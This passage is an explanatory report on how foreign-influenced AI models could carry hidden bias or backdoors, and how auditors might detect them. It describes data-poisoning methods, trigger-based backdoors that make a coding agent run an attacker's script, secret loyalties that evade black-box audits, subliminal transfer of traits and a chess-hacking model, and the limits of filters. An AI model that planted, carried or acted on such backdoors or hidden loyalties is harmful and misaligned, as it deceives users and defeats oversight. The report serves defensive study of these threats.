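# Detecting hidden bias and tampering in AI models developed under foreign influence

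## Where can an outsider affect how an AI model is made?

A large language model is, in practice, a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. A developer produces them through a development pipeline, the sequence of steps that runs from collecting data through pretraining, post-training and evaluation to packaging and deployment. Few developers use only their own people, data and machines at every step. Foreign influence is the ability of a foreign state, or of a party answerable to one, to affect a step of the pipeline through ownership, law, supply, employment or published data. The worry is that a small contribution from such a state or party could bias or weaken a model without anyone finding out.

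The US Federal Register's website, run by the National Archives, publishes newly proposed regulations. In September 2026, visitors could browse public comments on them with a search tool that ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), the tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time that posts about it appeared on social media. The week before, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying the models of Anthropic, an American developer.

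Experts thought the tool may have posed no national security risk, since the site's content was already public. Senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's security boundary for systems under Alibaba's control, which someone with the server records can check. The law professor Anupam Chander also saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, but said this depended on how the model was trained, which is much harder to check. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that Alibaba publishes the weights and anyone can run them on their own machines, so a copy inside a government data centre need not send anything to China. That copy could still, in principle, rank some objections to a regulation slightly lower than others because of its training. An undisclosed tilt towards some party or view in a model's ordinary answers is a hidden bias. Nobody has reported one in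 the Federal Register's tool.

### The steps of the pipeline

At every step, someone makes design choices, such as which websites to include, what a filter removes, how a grader scores an answer, and which random seed to use. The seed is the number that fixes the random decisions of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. An outsider can make one of these choices, or can supply or alter the material that the developer works on.

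Data collection is the easiest step for an outsider to reach, because much of the text for pretraining comes from the open web. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes, and on the web it requires no break-in. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two cheap routes. The first uses datasets that are lists of links. Some of the linked domains have lapsed, and anyone who buys one can control what it supplies to people who download the dataset later. The agencies put the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. The second route uses Wikipedia, which releases snapshots twice a month. A false edit can enter a snapshot before other editors correct it, and by one analysis, attackers could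 poison as much as 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia this way.

Curators can close off the lapsed domains by publishing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every item, so that downloaders can discard whatever no longer matches. This doesn't work for freshly crawled pages, which have no original to match. The developer's main protection there is that attackers cannot know whether the text they plant will survive filtering or have the intended effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering written for American policymakers, calls this a "spray and pray" operation. But an attacker may not need to plant much text. In an experiment the study cites, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights.

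Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the developer adjusts the weights over that body of text. It relies on chips and a great deal of software made by others, and often runs in other companies' data centres. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), writing with agencies of seven other countries, lists software libraries, accelerator drivers and firmware, and outside service providers among the possible entry points for an attacker. In 2024 someone compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed malware that mined cryptocurrency. An attacker with similar access might be able to change data or weights. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude edits to the weights, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and log each copy's error rate, which makes sudden damage easy to notice. They worry more that an attacker could train a poisoned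 model elsewhere and replace the developer's whole file with it.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Contractors may write the examples or grade the answers, and users contribute when a developer trains on their thumbs-up ratings. Most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs a position inside the company or its supply chain. From there, the attacker can study the filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, though they offer no measurement.

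Outsiders can affect evaluation if they write, host or know the tests. A party that knows the questions can adjust the model to pass the tests without fixing the flaw. Developers may also compare a model with earlier reference data, but the comparison is useless if someone has corrupted that data too.

Packaging turns the weights into a file that others can load, sometimes with accompanying code. An attacker can hide malicious code in the package so that it runs when a user opens the file. The Australian Signals Directorate cites research from 2025 in which such files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms, undetected by security checks. Once the model is in service, whoever hosts it can also change the filters around it. A checksum, which is a hash of the whole file, confirms that a buyer has received what the publisher released, but it can't show what went into the file before release.

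### Channels of foreign influence

Ownership gives the most access. An owner can direct staff at every step, and a state that can compel the company has the same access without owning any of it. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, a US congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek covertly manipulates results to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee is openly adversarial toward Chinese companies, but if it is right about the law, the bias would be company policy and would not require anyone at DeepSeek to be disloyal or compromised.

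Ownership can also change, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that its effect on performance or bias may change over time, so a check made at purchase can become outdated. Australia's Department of Home Affairs publishes a template for assessing a vendor's exposure to foreign ownership, control or influence, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since told company boards to consider the same exposure in their AI vendors. For Australian organisations, foreign vendors include American laboratories, and iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports that this advice came after a US order restricting access to an Anthropic model.

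A supplier's access depends on what it supplies. A firm that grades a model's answers may have access only to the grades it produces, while a cloud host may be able to reach the data, code and weights.

Upstream models are existing models from which developers build new ones. Whoever trained the upstream model has a deep influence on the new ones, having already settled most of the design choices, but has almost no control over what later developers do with it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

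A dispute in Australia shows how hard it can be to establish a model's origins. In November 2026, Trellis Data, a Canberra company with defence contracts, released a model called Agentaus 1 and advertised it as "sovereign". *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (Information Age, 2026) reports that testers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, got answers from it on topics sensitive in China that matched DeepSeek's word for word or nearly so. Trellis replied that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, the tool that splits text into numbered pieces, that a tokeniser carries "no weights, no knowledge, no opinions", and that its national security clients use a different model. It did not comment on whether it had built Agentaus 1 on DeepSeek. Trellis is right about tokenisers, but a shared tokeniser would not explain the matching answers.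 A DeepSeek base model would, and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, might.

Distillation also runs in the other direction. According to a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), Alibaba improved the Qwen family by training on the outputs of American models. The agencies object to this as theft, but it also means that a "Chinese" model on an American government website may have been partly descended from American ones.

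All of this can happen without a plot, in which case an investigator would find no attacker. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, separates cases in which the Chinese state directly uses AI systems from those in which Chinese models simply spread. It holds that "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", the spread embeds party ideology and security flaws abroad.

Anyone, including a foreign state, can try to affect a model through published data, but this route gives the least access. Insiders have the most access, but few people are in that position. They hold legitimate credentials and know where monitoring is weak, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit them. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle data and weights every day with little supervision. An outside intruder has to break in first, and then has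 whatever access the stolen credentials allow.

Banerjee and Aarne judge from motive and capability that nation-states are the most likely attackers and that insiders are moderately likely. They cite a 2025 incident as proof that such attacks already happen, but it was the work of one person. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then bypass the safeguards of its R1 model. The Australian Signals Directorate states that adversaries are already poisoning training data but names no incident.

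### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort the possible damage by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. They consider this relatively easy to notice, since developers constantly measure performance. Subversion leaves the model capable but makes it serve the attacker's purposes. They divide subversion into three grades.

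They consider systematic ideological bias, such as a steady sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, the least concerning form because it is the easiest to detect. The slant appears all the time, so an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on politically sensitive topics. They accept that the bias could still do real harm if every official relied on the same slanted model.

That argument holds for a broad slant on a subject that evaluators already suspect. It is weaker for a narrow or slight one, and the Agentaus tests suggest that even detecting a familiar slant can depend on the test conditions. The think tank's testers saw DeepSeek's wording after switching off the model's reasoning mode, blocking its web searches and setting its randomness to zero. The wording did not recur when they used the company's public web application, which does not let users turn off web search or randomness.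 Banerjee and Aarne themselves note that people also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Without an agreed baseline, an evaluator can measure a difference between two models and still be unable to tell which one is slanted.

A basic backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be a nonsense string or something more ordinary. For example, a model might write subtly insecure software when the input suggests it is working on US government code. An evaluator who never supplies the trigger will see a model that behaves normally.

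Banerjee and Aarne's gravest category is the sophisticated secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. In the sophisticated form, the model plans on that party's behalf across many situations, without a trigger. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness or agency for this but might soon. They add that the attacker's method could be the same at every level of severity. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias could lead a stronger one to pursue a goal and hide it. If so, a developer who keeps reusing old data could see the harm grow with each new generation of models, even if the attacker does nothing more.

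### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can find depends first on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the standard categories. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, watch the internal activity as the model computes, and retrain it to bring out dormant behaviour. Process access, which the paper calls "outside-the-box", covers the data, code and records from the model's development. There are also intermediate arrangements, including one in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them.

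White-box access to a model's weights does not include process access, which covers its training data and code. Process access alone does not let someone query the model. An agency that downloads Qwen has white-box access immediately but no process access. The same agency may have only black-box access to a closed model from a domestic company, so in this one respect the foreign model is more open to inspection.

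### What "undetectable" can mean

Researchers and officials often call tampering undetectable, but they can mean three different things, each of which supports a different degree of assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated property holds, given what someone checked and how.

"Undetectable" often means only that routine tests missed the problem. Nearly any well-made backdoor is undetectable in this sense, because standard benchmarks do not contain its trigger. A better test may be enough to find it.

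A stronger claim is that an auditor with stated access and a stated budget missed the tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026) give an example in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users towards extreme acts, but only when a user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. In new conversations that met both conditions, the models did so about 70 percent of the time. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

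Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box questioning techniques. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew the activating condition but not the politician. When they were given the politician's name, they succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of attempts on these three models, depending on the technique and the model. Each result is based on 30 responses, so a technique that detected nothing could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 percent. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 responses per model at each level of knowledge. That would lower the upper limit to about 2 percent if the responses were independent, but they were not fully independent because each prompt ran three times.

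Access to the training data made the loyalty detectable. Another AI model rated random samples of the training conversations for signs of concern and picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the mixture, though it raised more false alarms as their share fell. The test was fairly easy because the poisoned conversations openly showed an assistant encouraging violence. Banerjee and Aarne cite a different attack in which a filter given an exact description of how the poisoning worked still failed to remove it.

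In the strongest sense, tampering is undetectable when there is a proof, usually resting on a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient procedure can tell the tampered model from a clean one. Cryptographers have proved this for some tampering methods. A larger testing budget does not help in these cases, but each proof covers only the kind of access it specifies and may not apply to an auditor who can see the training records.

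## How little poisoned data does it take?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. If an attacker publishes a few hundred pages with the wrong date for a famous battle, those pages have little lasting effect, because the model also trains on thousands of pages with the right date.

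A backdoor avoids this competition. Its trigger can be a phrase that never appears in ordinary text, so only the attacker's documents show what should follow it. A developer can add billions of clean tokens without adding a single example that contradicts those documents. The extra training may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, because it changes weights the backdoor depends on. A hidden bias should be harder to plant, at least on a widely discussed subject, because ordinary text contains other views of it. Experiments with small amounts of poisoned data have mostly used backdoors, so their numbers do not carry over directly to bias.

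### 250 documents

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption, poisoning them would take more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison models of different sizes.

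They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

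The model was trained to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour harmless in itself. Each poisoned document began as normal text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

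The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model trained on much more clean text, but this did not protect it. A chart published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, shows that 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model.

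In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and tested poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whatever their share of the data. The attack needed somewhat more examples when many fell into the same batch. They suspect that success depends on the number of separate adjustments to the weights, but they did not test this.

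### Poison in post-training

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They fitted an equation to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

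Here n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86 percent. Dataset size has very little effect in this equation. If the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned ones to keep the same success rate. The paper cautions that other equations could fit the same data, so this one describes the range tested and should not be extrapolated to much larger datasets.

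The absolute numbers are small. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, even in a dataset of 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90 percent success on triggered prompts after poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent). A 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, is closer to hidden bias. About 100 poisoned examples gave T5, an older language model, a negative slant on chosen words or phrases. If the phrase were the name of a politician or a company, every mention of it would trigger the backdoor, which would in practice work as a bias.

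A single contractor could easily supply 100 examples. An attacker could also tamper with published datasets and models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Someone who supplies a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent, although AI agents can find the unusual edits.

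### What later clean training removes

Developers usually train a model further after the poison has gone in, and this can weaken the poison's effect. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

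Examples that opposed the behaviour worked much faster. The team took GPT-3.5 models that switched to German and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the switching, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, and a developer who does not know that a backdoor exists cannot write examples against it.

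Ordinary safety training counteracts some behaviours because it includes many examples of harmful requests being refused. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 90 examples planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, deactivated it. Souly and colleagues cite similar results from Zhang and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors in pretraining. Post-training mostly removed the backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, but those that produced gibberish remained. Safety training doesn't address gibberish after a strange phrase, and it may not address how a model ranks comments on a regulation either.

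Souly and colleagues did not put their own gibberish models through post-training. They state that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training, and that more complex behaviours may need more data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty was getting any chosen text into a developer's corpus, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

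### An agent that runs an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour through the whole pipeline. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 to train models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Every model received the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 short documents, was poison.

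The team then applied three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, so one memorised command would give them lasting control over the user's machine.

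Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the agent was deployed. An attacker targeting a particular ministry or contractor could presumably choose a trigger in the same way.

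The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. After post-training, the prose documents were far more effective. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests when the documents were prose and 3.2 percent when they were imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that the model learns a habit from the conversations, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a belief from the prose. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use its tools without correcting that belief.

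The team got the 92.7 percent figure by giving the agent each request 32 times and counting a success if any response contained the command. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rate was about half.

| Model size (weights) | File path: any of 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts |
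|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three random seeds, and results varied widely between seeds. For the middle model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24 to 84 percent. The ranges for the largest and smallest models did not overlap, so the rise with model size is probably real.

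On requests without the trigger, the agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of responses, and they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. Before post-training, even a test that included the trigger would have been unreliable. At that stage, the largest model wrote the command in an average of only 30 percent of responses to requests with the file-path trigger. The rate rose to 92 percent after fine-tuning, apparently because the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests.

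### Number or percentage

Hu and colleagues, who describe their poison as a percentage, found that larger models were easier to attack. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well at every model size. Both can be right, because the experiments held different things constant. Hu and colleagues used the same corpus for every model, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples stayed the same while model size changed. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, larger models also got more clean text. If larger models learn more from a few examples, and extra clean text slightly weakens the poison's effect, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

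According to Souly and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues concluded in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues infer that larger models trained on more data will become steadily easier to backdoor. Their own main results show less of an increase with size, but producing gibberish is such a simple behaviour that even the small models may have learned it about as well as they could.

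Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the malicious command never appeared after post-training in any model they tried. With the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced it on 1.4 percent of requests after 2,500 documents and on 0.8 percent after 50,000. Each figure comes from a single run, and the lower rate with more poison shows how noisy they are. A side experiment that trained each smaller model on a smaller corpus could in principle have shown whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the corpus. In that experiment, the middle model produced the command on 20.8 percent of requests after 50,000 documents, far above the largest model's 0.8 percent, but this too was a single run.

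For one of the largest models, trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent of the corpus would be 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. Someone would probably notice a campaign of that size. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than the percentage, the original 500,000 might be enough, or a few hundred for a simple behaviour. Poisoning 0.1 percent of a corpus is sometimes feasible, however. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who fully exploited Wikipedia's snapshots could alter about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open corpus.

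Neither team could test this on frontier models. Their largest models had 13 billion and 4 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, based on a trend across three small sizes. They also leave open what happens in midtraining, a phase after the main pretraining in which many developers now concentrate on high-quality text. Their agent repeated one fixed command. An agent that writes subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service, but whether pretraining poison can teach this remains untested.

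### Finding the documents by sampling

An inspector with access to the training data could draw documents at random and read them. Suppose that the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus make up 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 are bad. About one document in 1.04 million is then poisoned. The chance of drawing n documents and missing all the poison is

(1 − 1/1,040,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/1,040,000)

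If one document in 1,040,000 is poisoned, a reviewer would need to draw about 3.1 million documents at random (1,040,000 × ln 20) for a 95 percent chance of including at least one poisoned document. At one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year, reading them would take roughly 26 person-years. The result is very different for other doses.

| Corpus and poison | Poisoned share | Documents to read | Reading time |
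|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens, 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 1 in 1.04 million | 3.1 million | 26 person-years |
| 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents (hypothetical) | 1 in 40 million | 120 million | 1,000 person-years |
| 100 billion tokens, 2,500 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 1 person-year |
| 100 billion tokens, 500,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 1 in 200 | 600 | 10 hours |

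An inspector reading random samples would probably need at most two working days to find poisoned data from the attack that succeeded 92.7 percent of the time. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, where about 3 percent of the conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would probably include at least one poisoned conversation. Sampling fails against attacks that need only a few documents in a large corpus, but researchers have so far demonstrated such attacks in pretraining only for simple behaviours.

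These figures assume that the reader recognises a bad document on sight. A reader who notices only half of the bad documents must read twice as many documents. Finding one bad document also leaves the rest in place. To cut the number from 250 to the 100 that proved too few, by reading alone, an inspector would have to read 60 percent of the corpus, about 1,300 person-years of work. It would be much quicker to identify the trigger in the first bad document and search the whole corpus for it, which works well if the trigger is a strange phrase but poorly if it is made of ordinary words.

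### What automated filters change

A filter is software that checks every document instead of a random sample. Its usefulness depends on how much of the poison it catches and how much clean text it flags by mistake. In the corpus of 260 million documents, a filter that catches 90 percent of the poison and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. Reading all of these would take a little over two person-years, but the developer could discard them unread and lose only about 0.1 percent of the corpus. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 with which the attack failed.

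An attacker who expected a filter to catch 90 percent of poisoned documents could plant 2,500 so that 250 got through. If the filter caught 99 percent, the attacker would need to plant 25,000. Better filters therefore force attackers to use more poison, which also makes it easier to find by sampling the data. This assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. The assumption fails if the attacker has studied the filter, and a catch rate measured on familiar poison is then a poor guide to how much the filter will catch.

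Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, because an attack needs so little of it to work. Their own runs with the rare-string trigger are more encouraging. Cutting the poison from 0.1 to 0.01 percent of the corpus, as a filter that caught 90 percent of it would, reduced the attack's success rate from 20 percent of requests to 0.8 percent. They did not repeat these runs with the file-path trigger, where the attack was much stronger.

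The evidence is more convincing about what a filter would miss. A page that turns into random tokens is easy to flag, but a short note about a software change is harder to catch. A file path containing a company's name does not look suspicious, and even the malicious command resembles those in many genuine installation guides. The filter would have to detect that a plausible technical statement is false and that someone planted it on purpose. Some poison has no visible signs, so even someone who read every document carefully would miss it.

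For these reasons Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking what an agent does than in cleaning its data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the command, and a monitor can block it or ask a person to confirm it. This defence suits sabotage that ends in a recognisable action, but not a slightly slanted summary or ranking, where there is no such command to block.

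## Can a bias pass through data that looks harmless?

Some training data changes a model's preferences even though a careful reader would find nothing objectionable in it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and then asked it to continue strings of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

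In experiments of this kind, the model that writes the data is the teacher and the model that trains on it is the student. The student never receives the instruction about owls. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They also fine-tuned a teacher to behave maliciously in general and removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student trained on the remaining data still became malicious.

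*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers across all the replies, which destroyed only their order, sharply reduced the effect. So the student had not simply learned to associate certain numbers with owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds that numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass the preference to a Qwen model, which suggested that teacher and student must come from the same base model.

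### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a small change d to those weights gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on some text. If squared error measures the mismatch, the student's own change s is approximately

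s ≈ η JᵀJd

Here η is the size of the step, and J is a table of how strongly each output on that text responds to each weight. The dot product of the two changes shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

s · d ≈ η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs on that text, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different table J, so the two tables no longer combine into a square and the student could move towards the teacher or away from it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses the same fact in a fuller analysis of many training steps.

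*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first training step. Later steps can fit the teacher's text while moving the weights in directions unrelated to the trait. The theorem explains why transfer is possible, but only experiments can show how strong it will be.

### The same data, 3 percent or 87 percent

For a few months in 2026, the effect seemed like it might be specific to one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

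In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the peak to a flaw in that comparison, which used one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. They trained students on 25,800 number strings from a teacher that preferred cats. The student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 strings, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. A reviewer therefore cannot clear a dataset without knowing how the developer will train on it.

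Bias in the student is also hard to test for, because it may show up only under certain prompts or questions. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt (a standing instruction) that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same prompt, 13.0 percent with an empty prompt, and 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual prompt. The training prompt worked rather like a trigger, though nobody had planted one. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up their teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers, so an evaluator who asks only the direct question could miss most of the bias.

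### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student must share a base model, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models with well-documented training. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among those students, the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, the share fell to 19 percent and the median gain to 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Number strings can therefore carry a preference between unrelated models, but the effect is usually very small.

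Some forms of distillation pass on bias more easily. In one common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. They had screened mentions of bears out of the text, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the word "bear". When they used only the teacher's most likely tokens and deleted animal names from the probabilities, almost no preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. A filter that checks only the text would miss bias passed on through the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher has its full probabilities, whereas customers of closed models usually get text and at most a few probabilities.

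### From owls to politics

Traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for owls can also pass this way, at least in part. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that process images, but again with simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues tried harder cases, with teacher and student from the same base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number strings. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It had acquired part of the backdoor even though the number strings contained no female names and no French.

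In another experiment, the teacher model cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Student models trained on numbers it generated tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Every student did worse than its teacher, and one skill transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to hidden bias. They trained pairs of Llama models, the teachers, to answer survey questions as opposing groups would, for example Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets: commonsense puzzles, a general exam and school maths. The researchers trained smaller student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these answers. For every student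 model and every test set, students of opposing teachers came to lean in their teachers' directions, including on survey questions the teachers had not been trained on.

The lean also passed through the maths problems, which are a cleaner test than the general exam because the exam includes some questions on ethics and foreign policy. It transferred most weakly to the Qwen student. The students had at most about 3 billion weights, so the experiment does not establish how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The experiment does cover the case that matters most here, in which a developer uses a foreign model only to label routine technical data.

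### What filters and rewriting remove

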